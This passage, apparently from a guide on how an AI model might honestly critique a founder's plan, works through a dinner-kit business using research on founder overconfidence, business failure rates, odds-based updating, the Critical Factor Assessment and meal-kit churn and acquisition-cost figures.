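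The excess was much larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that the other players had volunteered for the same reason. A good cook makes a similar mistake by comparing the dinner kits with what most people cook at home, rather than with what's sold by others who were also good enough to start a food business.

Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, object that neither the experiment nor most surveys show a mistake. Their main example can be shown with 15 drivers. Five are highly skilled, five are average and five are poor, but none of them know which group they are in. Over a year, the skilled drivers have no accidents, two of the average drivers have one, and so do four of the poor drivers. Nine drivers therefore have a clean record, and since five of the nine are highly skilled, each can correctly think "I'm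 probably in the top third". So 60% of the drivers rate themselves above average without reasoning badly.

The same can happen in the entry experiment. If two players can both answer the sample question, each has good reason to think they're more likely to win than the other, and both may enter. Benoît and Dubra add that truly overconfident players should have lost money on average, but they did not do so in the version without the volunteers.

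This is a good objection to counting how many people rate themselves above average, but a weaker one to averaging the odds they give themselves. If owners know that six in ten businesses like theirs succeed, learning about themselves should make some more hopeful and others less so, but the odds they give themselves should still average six in ten. Benoît and Dubra prove a general version of this. Cooper's averages of 8.1 and 5.9 are inconsistent with it, unless the missing early failures explain the gap or the owners were thinking of a typical business rather than the average one.

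In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013), the two critics joined Moore to run tests that avoid the problem they had raised. People could bet either on scoring in the top 30% on a quiz or on a random draw with a 50% chance of winning. Anyone who prefers the quiz must think they have at least an even chance of reaching the top 30%. If 70 people in 100 choose the quiz and are right about their chances, about 35 of them should finish in the top 30, which is impossible because there are only 30 places. At most 60 can reasonably choose the quiz. The researchers ran several such tests in two experiments, and some showed real overplacement. They list two other sound studies that found it and two that didn't. Their own quizzes were easy, so the results are only weak evidence about founders.

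Lasting overconfidence doesn't prove bad reasoning. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows mathematically that it can persist in people who learn rationally, if effort pays off more for those with greater ability. How much people learn from a result then depends on how hard they tried, which depends on how able they think they are. They may therefore correct overconfidence and underconfidence at different speeds.

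An assistant doesn't need to settle this debate, because the margin is $6 whether or not the founder's confidence is justified. It can't tell from a chat whether a founder is irrational or has drawn a fair conclusion from friends' praise, and calling the founder overconfident would only start an argument about character.

### Good reasons to start at poor odds

The economist Gustavo Manso argued in 2016 that starting a business can be a sensible experiment even if it will probably fail. A founder who can quit early loses little if the idea is bad and keeps the gains if it is good, so comparing owners' and employees' incomes at one moment understates the value of trying. Manso found that Americans who tried self-employment briefly and then returned to a salary earned about as much as similar people who had never left. But his argument depends on founders quitting in time, and many of the Canadian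 inventors in the previous section kept spending after experts advised them to stop.

Founders may also want something other than money. Hamilton estimated in 2000 that after ten years in business, the typical self-employed American earned 35% less than a job would have paid. The true gap may be smaller, because self-employed people tend to under-report their income in surveys. After ten years, owners know what they earn, so first-year optimism can't fully explain why they accept less. Hurst and Pugsley found in 2011 that many new owners mainly wanted to be their own boss or set their own hours, and only about a quarter wanted the business to grow as large as possible. An assistant that judged every plan by its expected profit would misunderstand many of these owners. Still, the dinner-kit founder can stay independent only until the savings run out.

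Optimism might also help a business succeed. The typical owner in Cooper's survey worked at least 60 hours a week, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that confidence makes such hours bearable and setbacks less discouraging. Lemoine's model implies that managers could get more effort from employees by giving feedback that leaves them, on average, overconfident. This may be the best case for a flattering assistant, but extra effort is worthwhile only if the work pays, and a founder whose plan has too little margin can work 60 hours a week and still go without a salary.

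*Curb your enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) found that people who had been more optimistic than average as employees earned some 30% less than others after going into business, even after allowing for their earlier wages. Among people who remained employees, the optimists earned more. This suggests that optimism leads people into businesses they would have done better to avoid, rather than being harmful in general. The study can't rule out that optimists also run their businesses worse, or that they accept lower earnings for work they enjoy.

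Society may still gain if too many people start businesses, because customers get more choice and later founders can learn from the failures. But the founder pays for those lessons, so an adviser who hides the odds for the public good is using the founder's savings without permission. A founder who knows the odds can still choose to go ahead.

### What to ask before judging

The same plan can be a reasonable bet for one person and a terrible one for another. Before giving an overall judgement, an assistant needs to know what the founder wants, how far the business has got, how much money and time are at risk, who else would bear the loss, and what the founder can't undo. Five questions cover this:

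- What do you want from this: a living, a big company, independence, or a chance to see whether you like it?
- Has anyone paid for it yet?
- How much money and time can you afford to lose, and when would you stop?
- Who else loses if it fails, and do they know how much?
- Could you get your job back, and have you signed anything?

The assistant should ask first when it can't say anything useful without the answer. If someone writes only "I want to sell dinner kits, is it a good idea?", the assistant has no price or cost to judge, and the plan could be anything from a hobby to a factory. One or two questions are enough to start, because answering five in a row feels like filling in a form.

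When the plan already contains the numbers, the assistant should answer at once and state its assumptions. The dinner-kit founder has supplied prices, costs and savings, and wanting independence wouldn't change any of them. The assistant can give its verdict on those figures, say it assumes the founder has no customers yet and no money beyond the $120,000, and then ask whether the resignation can wait. If it held back the bad news until the founder had answered all five questions, the founder might resign on Friday before hearing it.

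### Resigning on Friday or testing at weekends

After resigning, the founder must pay $9,000 a month in fixed costs and $4,000 in living costs, a total of $13,000. With no customers, $120,000 lasts about nine months. Any cost the plan leaves out, such as ovens or a deposit on the kitchen, shortens that. To keep three months' living costs for a job search, the founder would have to close after about eight months.

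Customers would extend the runway less than the founder might expect. If 100 people subscribed on the first day and none ever left, they would cost $4,000 to win and bring in $2,600 a month, and the money would last about eleven months instead of nine.

The founder could instead keep the job and sell 20 boxes each weekend from a kitchen rented by the hour. If the salary covers living costs and the boxes lose $2,000 over three months, the founder would have $118,000 left. If the founder resigned and had no customers, $81,000 would be left after the same period.

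The gap matters because the idea may be worth testing even if it probably won't work. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of leaving the founder $200,000 better off than staying in the job, and three months is enough to find out. The odds are invented, and the calculation ignores any salary above living costs.

| How the founder tests the idea | Loss if it fails | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
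| Resign and continue until the savings run out | $120,000 | loses $56,000 |
| Resign, but stop after three months | $39,000 | gains $8,800 |
| Keep the job and test at weekends | $2,000 | gains $38,400 |

The first average is one-fifth of $200,000 minus four-fifths of $120,000, and the others are calculated the same way. The idea and its odds are the same in every row, so the averages differ only because of how much it costs the founder to find out that the idea doesn't work. This illustrates Manso's argument, which supports testing the idea much more than it supports resigning.

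Even 20 customers are enough for a rough version of the churn test in the previous section. If five of them left in the first month, the founder should doubt the 5% churn figure, because a loss that large would happen in only about one in 400 such trials if the figure were right. The trial is a weaker test of acquisition cost, since the first 20 customers will probably be friends and neighbours, who are cheap to win and reluctant to cancel.

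Founders who can test an idea at weekends seem to do well. Raffiee and Feng found in 2014 that Americans who started a business alongside a job and later went full-time were about a third less likely to give it up than those who left their job at the outset. Part of the difference arises because people with weak ideas found out early and never went full-time. The chance to find out early is a good reason for the dinner-kit founder to start at weekends. Some founders can't, because their employment contract forbids a second business or their idea needs full-time work before there is anything to sell.

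### The right to take a bad bet

The founder may hear all this and resign anyway, which is the founder's right for the reasons given in the first section. But people can't really choose to take a risk they don't understand. A founder who believes the savings will last two years hasn't agreed to lose them in nine months. The assistant should therefore state how much the founder could lose, how soon, and what would have to go right.

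The assistant also mustn't exaggerate the danger to keep the founder in a job. That takes the decision away from the founder just as flattery does, and it is harder to notice because it looks responsible.

Autonomy is a weaker argument when other people bear the loss. If half of the $120,000 belongs to a partner who thinks the plan is already profitable, the founder is risking the partner's money too. The assistant can't overrule that decision either, but it should ask whether the partner has seen the nine-month figure, and it can offer to help explain it.

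Once the founder understands the risk, repeating the warning in every reply becomes nagging. Suppose the founder writes, "I know it could all be gone in nine months, and I'd still rather try than spend another year at this desk." The assistant should then help reduce how much the founder could lose, for example by looking for a kitchen with a monthly lease and agreeing on a date to stop.

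## Choosing and using a failure rate

The one-in-five chance used to compare resigning with testing at weekends was invented. For a real estimate, the assistant should start with what happened to similar businesses, because founders' estimates of their odds are unreliable. But people use "failure" for anything from closing to disappointing investors, and published rates range from about one in five to more than nine in ten, so the assistant has to know which outcomes were counted as failure before quoting a rate.

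### What the American figures count

Most failure rates quoted for the United States come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles them from the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. Its *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers 9.5 million private workplaces but leaves out self-employed people and 2.4 million establishments with no employees. A founder who cooks alone and hires nobody might never appear in these figures.

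The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts establishments, which are usually single locations, not companies. A chain's new branch counts as a new establishment, according to the bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*. A branch has a head office to cover its early losses, so including branches probably makes the survival rates look better than they are for first-time founders. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the two agencies' total counts of establishments differed by roughly 1.6 million by 2023, partly because many firms have more locations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records.

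The survival tables count a business as open if it has employees in March, so a business whose owner lets the last employee go and carries on alone counts as closed. The tables don't record whether a business closed because the owner went bankrupt, retired, took a better job or had some other reason. Founder Reports' *Business Failure Statistics* reports roughly 1.2 million closures and about 24,000 business bankruptcies in 2024, or about one bankruptcy for every 50 closures. Founder Reports also lists a sale as a kind of closure, but the July edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) says the agency tries to link records when a business changes hands, so most businesses sold as going concerns should count as survivors.

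Some closures aren't failures. The economist Brian Headd found in 2003 that about a third of American owners whose business had closed considered it successful when it closed. Some failing businesses also still count as open, such as one that pays its staff but never its owner.

The first-year rate misses the quickest closures because each yearly group, or cohort, contains only businesses that survived to their first March (Jeanfreau, *Establishment Turnover in Utah*, 2025). A business that opens in May and closes by Christmas never enters the tables. Such closures are common. In *Characteristics of Survival*, Knaup followed establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 and found that 13% were gone within six months.

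### How many businesses close

The rates below come from LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of the federal data up to March 2025.

| Industry | Closed within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All private businesses | 22.1% | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| Information | 28.4% | 54.3% | 70.0% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 22.3% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
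| Manufacturing | 19.9% | 41.6% | 54.7% |
| Retail trade | 15.6% | 40.2% | 55.8% |
| Accommodation and food services | 14.7% | 40.7% | 58.4% |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 14.3% | 38.2% | 47.0% |

Each column follows a different cohort: businesses that opened in the year to March 2024, March 2020 and March 2015. Long-run survival rates have been steady across cohorts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 34.7% of the 2013 cohort were still open after ten years, and the 2015 cohort has the same rate. Axios (2025) gives a five-year survival rate of 51.6% for the 2019 cohort, and the 2020 cohort's was 51.4%.

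The risk of closing falls as a business ages. In the 2013 cohort, 20.4% closed in the first year, about 13% of the remainder closed in the second, and about 8% of those still open closed in the tenth. A business in that cohort that had lasted two years had a 62% chance of lasting another five, compared with 51% for a new one. So before quoting any rate, the assistant needs to know whether the founder has started trading.

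The agency updates these tables once a year, most recently on 28 October 2026. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 75,380 establishments opened in Florida in the year to March 2021, and 34,036 of them were still operating in March 2026. That five-year survival rate is down from 49.4% for the previous cohort. One state's figures can't show whether the national rate has fallen too, but the drop is a good reason for an assistant to look up the latest table instead of relying on a remembered number.

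The year a business opens also matters. In Utah, 42.4% of businesses started in 2008, as a recession began, lasted five years, compared with 51.0% of those started in 2017, according to Jeanfreau. Recent rates may look better than a founder should expect now, because pandemic aid kept many businesses open, as Manchester Ink Link's *Study* notes. Location matters about as much. Axios found five-year survival ranging from 41.1% in Washington state to 57.6% in West Virginia.

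The industry rates probably understate the risk in every industry. In Founder Reports' table for the 2015 cohort, 18 of the 19 industries have a lower first-year closure rate than the 20.4% for all businesses. Mining is the exception, but it is far too small to raise the average that much. Some businesses must therefore be missing from the industry rows, perhaps because they closed before being assigned to an industry.

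Founders outside the United States need local figures. Roughly four in ten new British businesses last five years, according to the Office for National Statistics. Its count includes many businesses without employees, which may explain why the rate is lower than the American one more than any difference between the two economies does. In Israel, Walla's *מחקר בחן יותר מ-6,000 סטארטאפים בישראל* (2026) reports on a study of more than 6,000 startups in 266 towns and villages, which found that survival was linked to more than the amount of capital raised. An assistant that has only an American rate for a founder in Haifa should say so.

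### Two popular myths

Well over half of new American businesses survive their first year, contrary to the common belief that half fail. The lowest regional rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) is 71.4%, for businesses that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008. Counting the early closures missing from that series doesn't make the belief true, because Knaup's figures include them and about 60% of those businesses were still open after two years.

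Nobody seems to know where the claim started. It may be a garbled version of "half fail within five years", which is roughly true. The Commerce Institute and Van Dyke (2025), in *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, both call the claim a myth, but Van Dyke makes a smaller mistake in correcting it. He attributes a first-year failure rate of 20.4% to 2024 data, but his one-, five- and ten-year figures are for the 2013 cohort, whose first year ended in 2014.

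The claim that 90% of startups fail is harder to correct because it usually comes without a time limit or a definition of "startup" or "fail". It doesn't seem to come from any dataset. For ordinary American businesses, it becomes roughly true only after decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) reports survival after 23 years, and *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) puts survival after three decades at around 13%.

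For companies backed by venture capital, the failure rate depends on what counts as failure. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School estimated in 2012 that investors lose all their money in 30–40% of high-potential American startups. He found that about three-quarters of venture-backed companies don't return their investors' capital, and that more than 95% of startups fail if failure means falling short of the projected return. Bradley (2026), in *7 Startup Pitfalls That Sink New Businesses*, says that more than two-thirds never generate a return for investors. A strict enough definition can bring the rate close to 90%, but none of these definitions suits a dinner-kit service funded from the founder's savings.

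The restaurant version of the claim is easier to trace, and the dinner-kit founder may well have heard it. Parsa and colleagues wrote in 2005 that a television advertisement for American Express had spread the claim that 90% of restaurants fail in their first year. They found a first-year failure rate of about 26% in Columbus, Ohio. Luo and Stark found in 2014 that 17% of independent restaurants in the western United States closed in their first year, compared with 19% of other new service businesses. *Business Survival*, which uses the federal data, also found that food services were no more likely to fail than other industries.

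### Staying open and getting paid

Survival rates don't measure what founders earn. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) covers founders of American venture-backed companies over about 20 years. These founders took a below-market salary, hoping for a large payment when their company was sold or went public. That payment averaged $5.8 million, but almost three-quarters of the founders received nothing beyond their salary, and a few received over a billion dollars.

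Hall and Woodward then found that a moderately cautious founder should accept a guaranteed sum only slightly above zero instead of this gamble. A few enormous payments make the average high, but to a founder who worries about paying the rent, a small chance at a billion dollars is worth little more than the same chance at ten million. The three-in-four chance of several underpaid years matters much more to that founder.

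Åstebro found a similar pattern in 2003 among the clients of the Canadian invention service described earlier. Of 1,091 inventions, 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned about 11% a year, but an inventor usually has only one. About 30 of the 1,091 inventions, or less than 3%, reached the market without losing money. Many of the other inventors stopped early and lost little.

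These results make it dangerous to tell someone with $120,000 that "the average founder does well." An assistant should give the typical result and, separately, the chance of a very large one. A dinner-kit service in a single city has almost no chance of a billion-dollar sale, so its founder can't use that possibility to justify a probable loss. Such a business is also less of an all-or-nothing bet, since it can stay small and still pay its owner a decent living.

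### From a rate to an estimate

The assistant must first name an outcome and a date. For the dinner-kit founder, success could mean still being open in five years or earning $4,000 a month before the savings run out. The founder probably cares more about the second, but the federal tables cover only the first. If the assistant uses them anyway, it should say that it is answering an easier question.

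The assistant should then choose the narrowest reference class with enough data. Suppose it finds 20 meal-kit companies that each served one city, and 12 of them closed within five years. That is 60%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The list would probably be skewed too, since newspapers write more about companies that raised a lot of money or collapsed suddenly. Food services as a whole are less similar to the plan, but they include thousands of openings a year, and the data don't depend on news coverage. The assistant could quote the broader rate and use the 20 companies as a weak reason to raise it a little.

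After stating the rate, the assistant adjusts it for what it knows about this plan. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. A 10% chance of success is odds of 1 to 9. The success rate in VCBench, a dataset for testing whether AI can pick successful founders, is close to 10%.

Now suppose the founder already has paying customers, and that this is three times as common among ventures that succeed as among those that fail. Multiplying the starting odds of success, 1 to 9, by three gives 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

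The same calculation can be done by counting ventures. Of 100 ventures, 10 succeed and 90 fail. If 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures had paying customers at this stage, that makes 6 successes and 18 failures. So 6 of the 24 ventures with paying customers succeeded, which is 25% again. Tripling the base rate itself would be wrong, because it would give 30% here and an impossible 150% if the base rate were 50%.

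The answer changes a lot if the reference class is wrong. The evidence in this table is the same in every row.

| Base rate of success | Odds before the evidence | Odds after | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

An assistant that mistakes a local service business for a venture-backed startup could move a founder from the last row to the second, or even the first. Misjudging the strength of the evidence often causes a smaller error. With a base rate of 10%, the chance of success is 18% if the evidence is twice as common among successes as among failures, and 36% if it is five times as common.

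The multiplier is nearly always a guess, because few people have measured how much more common paying customers are among businesses that last. It therefore makes sense to try a low and a high value and give the founder the range of estimates. The assistant also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If friends love the recipes and the same friends have ordered a box, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two. If the reference class already consists of businesses with paying customers, the founder's paying customers are no reason to raise the estimate again.

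### A rate for the dinner-kit plan

A company that packs measured ingredients and delivers them could belong to food services, retail or manufacturing. The choice makes little difference, because 40% to 42% of new businesses in each sector close within five years.

The inclusion of new branches matters more, because this founder would be opening a new firm with one location. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) covers only firms of that kind. In leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, 44% of them were still open after four years. In the 2013 cohort of accommodation and food businesses, which includes new branches, the figure was 60%. The first group is more like the dinner-kit business, but its firms opened in 1998 and went through the 2001 recession, and the two sources treat early closures differently. It is therefore hard to say how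 much of the gap comes from the branches.

The assistant could reasonably tell the founder that 40–60% of businesses like this one close within five years. A more precise figure would hide the uncertainty about which group of businesses is the right comparison.

That range is useful to someone who feels certain of success. Closing would be an ordinary outcome, which is a good reason to avoid a five-year lease and decide in advance how much of the savings to risk. The range is also too low to justify telling the founder that the business will almost certainly fail merely because it is new. But the founder can't learn from it whether the business would pay $4,000 a month, or would do so within the nine months that the savings last. It also averages together plans with good numbers and plans with bad ones.

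A flaw in the plan's numbers can easily affect the estimate more than the base rate does. Suppose the assistant finds a flaw that is 20 times as common among businesses that close within five years as among those that survive (an invented figure). If half of similar businesses survive, the flaw lowers the founder's chance to about 5%. If 60% survive, the chance falls to about 7%, and if 40% survive, to about 3%. With a flaw this serious, the choice of reference class barely matters, so the assistant's time is better spent checking the plan than refining the base rate.

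### When a failure rate misleads

A base rate belongs in the critique if it would change what this founder expects or does, and one sentence is usually enough. If an assistant starts every critique with "half of all businesses close within five years", a founder with three signed contracts gets the same warning as one who loses money on every sale, and neither learns anything about their own plan. The founders in Howell's competitions, by contrast, responded to how their own venture ranked.

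A rate can also be too broad to be useful. The figure for all American businesses covers dentists, oil drillers and new bank branches. Among the industries in the 2013 cohort, ten-year survival ranged from 24.5% in mining to 50.5% in agriculture. A founder who hears only the overall 34.7% can't tell which end of that range their business is closer to, even though the same agency publishes a more specific figure.

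The worst case is a statistic that nobody measured. AI models sometimes produce precise figures with no source, and searching the web only partly solves this, because it has many bad figures too. NewBizRadar's *New Business Survival Rate by State* ranks Utah first, with 83% of new businesses surviving their first year, but the federal data in LendingTree's analysis give 76.3%, which is below the national average. Founder Reports gives Utah a ten-year failure rate of 52.8%, although its own table gives 64.5%. The 52.8% is the figure for utilities, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

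Reading a table carefully can expose such errors. In a DesignRush dataset, business survival in Washington state rises from 47.4% in the second year to 55.6% in the third. Businesses don't reopen in such numbers, so the columns probably follow different cohorts, and anyone who reads them as tracking one group over time will be misled.

An assistant that quotes a failure rate should say where it comes from, when the businesses opened and what counts as failing. If it can't, it should leave the number out and could say, "I don't know of a reliable failure rate for meal kits in a single city." That may sound less expert than "80% close within two years", but a founder might use the unsupported figure in planning.

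## Finding the flaw that decides the case

An assistant could easily name twenty risks in the dinner-kit plan, from food poisoning to a competitor with better photographs. Most of them would also apply to a food business that went on to thrive. Listing a fault that is equally common among businesses that last and businesses that close doesn't help the founder judge whether this plan will work.

Listing trivial flaws also makes the serious one look milder. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that people draw weaker conclusions from a telling fact when irrelevant details surround it. Their participants weren't judging business plans, but a founder hoping for good news has even more reason to discount a serious flaw when it's listed among minor ones.

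Lists can also split one problem into separate items. "Customers may leave sooner than expected" and "advertising may cost more than expected" look like two moderate risks. The business in the dinner-kit plan survives either one but not both, and the list doesn't show that.

### Sorting the faults

The assistant can sort the flaws by taking them one at a time and assuming that everything else goes as the founder hopes. A flaw is decisive if the plan still fails. It is repairable if it does real damage but the founder can remove it with a known and affordable change. It is minor if the plan works even if no one fixes it.

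A five-year kitchen lease is repairable if the landlord also rents by the month. A dull logo is minor. A box that costs more to deliver than customers will pay is decisive. A decisive flaw may also be fixable, but the plan fails until the founder fixes it. The assistant has to test faults together when they affect the same calculation, like the two about customers and advertising.

### The Critical Factor Assessment

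The Canadian centre that rated inventors' ideas sorted faults in a similar way. According to Åstebro and Koehler, its analysts rated each idea on 37 factors, giving an A for very good, a B for moderate or a C for a critical flaw. A single C put an idea in one of the bottom two overall grades, however many As it had. The analysts let strengths offset weaknesses only if they found few or no critical flaws.

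This method became the Critical Factor Assessment, and Andrew Maxwell later reduced it to eight factors. *Business angel early stage decision making* (Maxwell, Jeffrey and Lévesque, 2011) studied unedited recordings, about 45 minutes each, of 150 pitches to the five investors on the Canadian television show *Dragons' Den*. *Running ballistics on the Dragons eight silver bullets* (Deutsch and Lévesque, 2014) reports that the investors cut the 150 founders to 16, almost entirely by rejecting anyone who fell short on a single factor. The investors weighed strengths against weaknesses only after that cut.

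| Factor | Question | The dinner-kit plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features and benefits | Is it better than what customers use now, for the price? | Only friends have tried it |
| Readiness | Could it go on sale without more development? | Yes |
| Barriers to entry | Would a rival find it hard to copy? | No |
| Adoption | Has anyone bought it or promised to? | No |
| Supply chain | Is there a way to make it and get it to customers? | Costed but untried |
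| Market size | Is the market big enough for high growth? | No, it is one city |
| Experience | Has the founder done something similar? | Not stated |
| Financial expectations | Are the projections realistic? | Doubtful |

An investor who applied the rule strictly would find three or four reasons to reject this plan, but two of them, the small market and the ease of copying, matter much less to the founder. The television investors wanted a market of at least $5 million and preferred one above $20 million, whereas 375 dinner-kit subscribers would bring in about $702,000 a year. That is too small for an investor who needs a large sale, but it could be enough for a founder who needs $4,000 a month. The business would be easy to copy, but so is a bakery, and many bakers make a living. The assistant should therefore keep the rule that one flaw can be enough to reject a plan, but judge each flaw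 against what this founder wants.

The rule also suits investors for a reason that doesn't apply to founders. Maxwell says in *Failing Fast* that rejecting a plan for a single flaw may not be the most accurate method, but it takes investors the least effort. An investor with 150 pitches to review can throw away a few good ones, but the founder has only one plan. Deutsch and Lévesque similarly object that a founder without a distributor may need only an introduction to one, so rejecting the venture on the spot wastes a chance to fix it.

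The 80.9% accuracy reported for the assessment is that of a statistical model, not of the analysts' own verdicts or the eight-factor version. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski and Maxwell, 2025) says that the assessment's factors predicted the success of 561 ventures with that accuracy. The figure comes from *Key Success Factors for Technological Entrepreneurs' R&D Projects*, where the model had four inputs: expected profitability, technological opportunity, development risk, and how well the inventor could stop imitators from taking the gains.

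The analysts were right about 78.9% of 559 ideas, counting any sales as success. Calling every idea a failure would have been right 89.3% of the time, but useless to the 60 inventors whose ideas sold. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli found that a simple model counting strengths and critical flaws separately correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in later cases. So an idea's strengths are worth recording too, even if one flaw can outweigh them.

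### A language model as the assessor

Katcharovski and Maxwell tested whether AI could do the scoring. They had OpenAI models read transcripts of 600 pitches from the American show *Shark Tank* and grade each pitch on the eight factors. They then used statistical models to predict whether the investors would make a deal, based on the grades, the amount of money the founder wanted, and the share of the company offered in return.

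The best combination of factors and algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of 51 of 60 pitches not used to train it, or 85%. Always guessing "deal" would have scored roughly 66%, the share of all 600 pitches that ended in a deal. The researchers tried many combinations, so luck probably raised the top score somewhat. Versions that used all eight factors scored 75% and 78%.

In a smaller comparison on 31 pitches, GPT-4 with no framework recommended investing in 8 of the 13 that the investors had turned down. The version with the framework made that mistake only once, but it also rejected 6 of the 18 pitches that had won deals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the framework version seems to have had help from a statistical model trained on other pitches, while plain GPT-4 had only a short prompt. Still, approving most of the rejected pitches is what one would expect from an assistant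 that looks for merits first.

There is weaker evidence that the model can find the particular flaw. When three trained students graded the same 31 pitches, GPT-4's total scores agreed fairly well with theirs (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation for features and benefits was only 0.38. A total can be right while the individual grades are wrong, and a founder needs to know which factor got the C. The total was also the strongest single predictor of a deal, which fits poorly with the one-flaw rule, because a strong factor makes up for a weak one in a total.

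Newer models would probably grade better than GPT-4, but the test would still be based on which founders got deals. Investors can turn down a sound business because the founder wants too much money for too small a share, and they can back a business that closes within a year. The show's producers had also already screened the people who pitched. The test therefore supports using the eight questions as a checklist, but it doesn't show that the answers predict which businesses will succeed.

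### The calculation that decides the dinner-kit plan

Each subscriber brings in $26 a month after food, packing and delivery. To keep the number of subscribers steady, the founder has to spend money replacing those who leave. A subscriber's monthly value is therefore $26 minus the monthly churn rate times the cost of acquiring a new subscriber.

On the founder's figures, each subscriber contributes $26 − 0.05 × $40 = $24 a month. Fixed costs are $9,000 a month, so 375 subscribers would cover them, and about 542 would also cover the founder's living costs of $4,000 a month. That is a demanding but not absurd target for nine months.

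If 20% of subscribers leave each month and a new one costs $150, the business loses $4 a month per subscriber before fixed costs ($26 − 0.20 × $150 = −$4). Maintaining 100 subscribers loses $400 a month and maintaining 1,000 loses $4,000, so growth increases the loss and no number of subscribers can pay for the kitchen.

The value of one customer over time gives the same result. *e-Profits* (2025), a paper on predicting churn, calculates this value by dividing a customer's monthly profit by the share of customers who leave each month. At 20% churn, the average customer stays five months and brings in $130, which is $20 less than it cost to win that customer. At 5% churn, the average customer stays 20 months and brings in $520.

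The table gives the monthly value of a subscriber for several combinations, with the number of subscribers needed to cover fixed costs in brackets.

| Monthly churn | $40 to win a customer | $94 | $150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $24.00 (375) | $21.30 (about 423) | $18.50 (about 486) |
| 10% | $22.00 (about 409) | $16.60 (about 542) | $11.00 (about 818) |
| 20% | $18.00 (500) | $7.20 (1,250) | −$4.00 (never) |

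The founder needs 500 subscribers instead of 375 if only the churn figure is wrong, and about 486 if only the acquisition cost is wrong. An assistant that checked each assumption separately would call both errors manageable and miss that together they make the plan unworkable.

### What meal-kit companies' figures suggest

The assistant can judge which corner of the table is more realistic by looking at companies that already sell meal kits. Bloomberg Second Measure's *Competition heats up among meal kit companies like Blue Apron and HelloFresh* followed Americans who first bought from one of several companies in January 2022. Depending on the company, 57% to 69% bought again the next month, and 5% to 15% were still buying after 11 months. On average, the companies lost 16% to 24% of their remaining customers from this group each month. At the founder's rate of 5% a month, 57% would still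 have been buying after 11 months.

These figures probably overstate the problem a little. January sign-ups include people with New Year's resolutions and discount codes, and customers who had only paused that month are counted as lost. But the figures would have to overstate the problem a great deal for the true figure to be as low as 5%.

Acquisition costs are harder to estimate. Before going public in June 2017, Blue Apron said it had spent an average of $94 to win each customer since 2014. Business Insider's *Blue Apron is spending more than $400 for every new customer* gives about $460 for the latest 12 months, which is the marketing budget divided by the number of customers added. If "added" means the net increase, $460 is too high, because the budget covers replacing customers who left, but the net increase leaves those replacements out. The true cost was probably between the two figures,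 and even $94 is more than twice the founder's $40.

Business Insider adds that Blue Apron needed more than half a year to recoup the $460, since customers who joined in 2016 brought in $387 of revenue in their first six months. That estimate is too generous, because most of the revenue went on food and delivery. 451 Research's *A taste of the unexpected* puts the company's gross margin at 31%, which leaves about $120 of the $387, enough to cover $94 but only about a quarter of $460.

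Outsiders spotted the trouble before the sale. The Spoon (2017) reported that Blue Apron's filing left out its retention and churn rates, so the marketing scholar Daniel McCarthy estimated them from the figures it did contain. He concluded that the company was losing money on roughly 70% of the customers it attracted. He told The Spoon that he saw no path to profit if future customers resembled past ones.

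Blue Apron's newer customers cost more to win and spent less than earlier ones, and its share price fell by 70% within five months. Rapid growth had made the business look healthy. It held 53% of a market that analysts expected to grow by 20% a year, according to the teaching case *Blue Apron* (McCarthy and Schwartz, 2018).

So 20% churn and a $150 acquisition cost look much more realistic than 5% and $40. The assistant should say that a local founder might win customers more cheaply than a national company, through neighbours and word of mouth. But with 20% churn and Blue Apron's $94 acquisition cost, the founder would still need 1,250 subscribers to cover fixed costs.

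The founder's table also leaves out an assumption, that every subscriber pays for a box every week, or 13 a quarter. Meal-kit companies usually let people skip weeks, and Blue Apron's customers averaged 4.1 orders in the first quarter of 2017, according to Fortune (2017). At $6 a box, that rate would cut the founder's monthly margin from $26 to about $8. Some of those customers joined or left partway through the quarter, so the average overstates how much people skip. Even so, with a margin of $8 and the founder's own churn and acquisition cost, the business would need about 1,450 subscribers instead of 375. An assistant should ask about skipped weeks before it disputes the rest of the table.

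### Looking for a repair

A decisive flaw may be fixable, so the assistant should work out how big a change the fix would take. At 20% churn and $150 per customer, raising the price from $36 to $37 turns a loss of $4 per subscriber into a gain of 33 cents. That isn't enough, because the founder would then need 27,000 subscribers to pay for the kitchen. At $40 a box the gain is $13.33, and 675 subscribers would be enough if the higher price doesn't drive people away.

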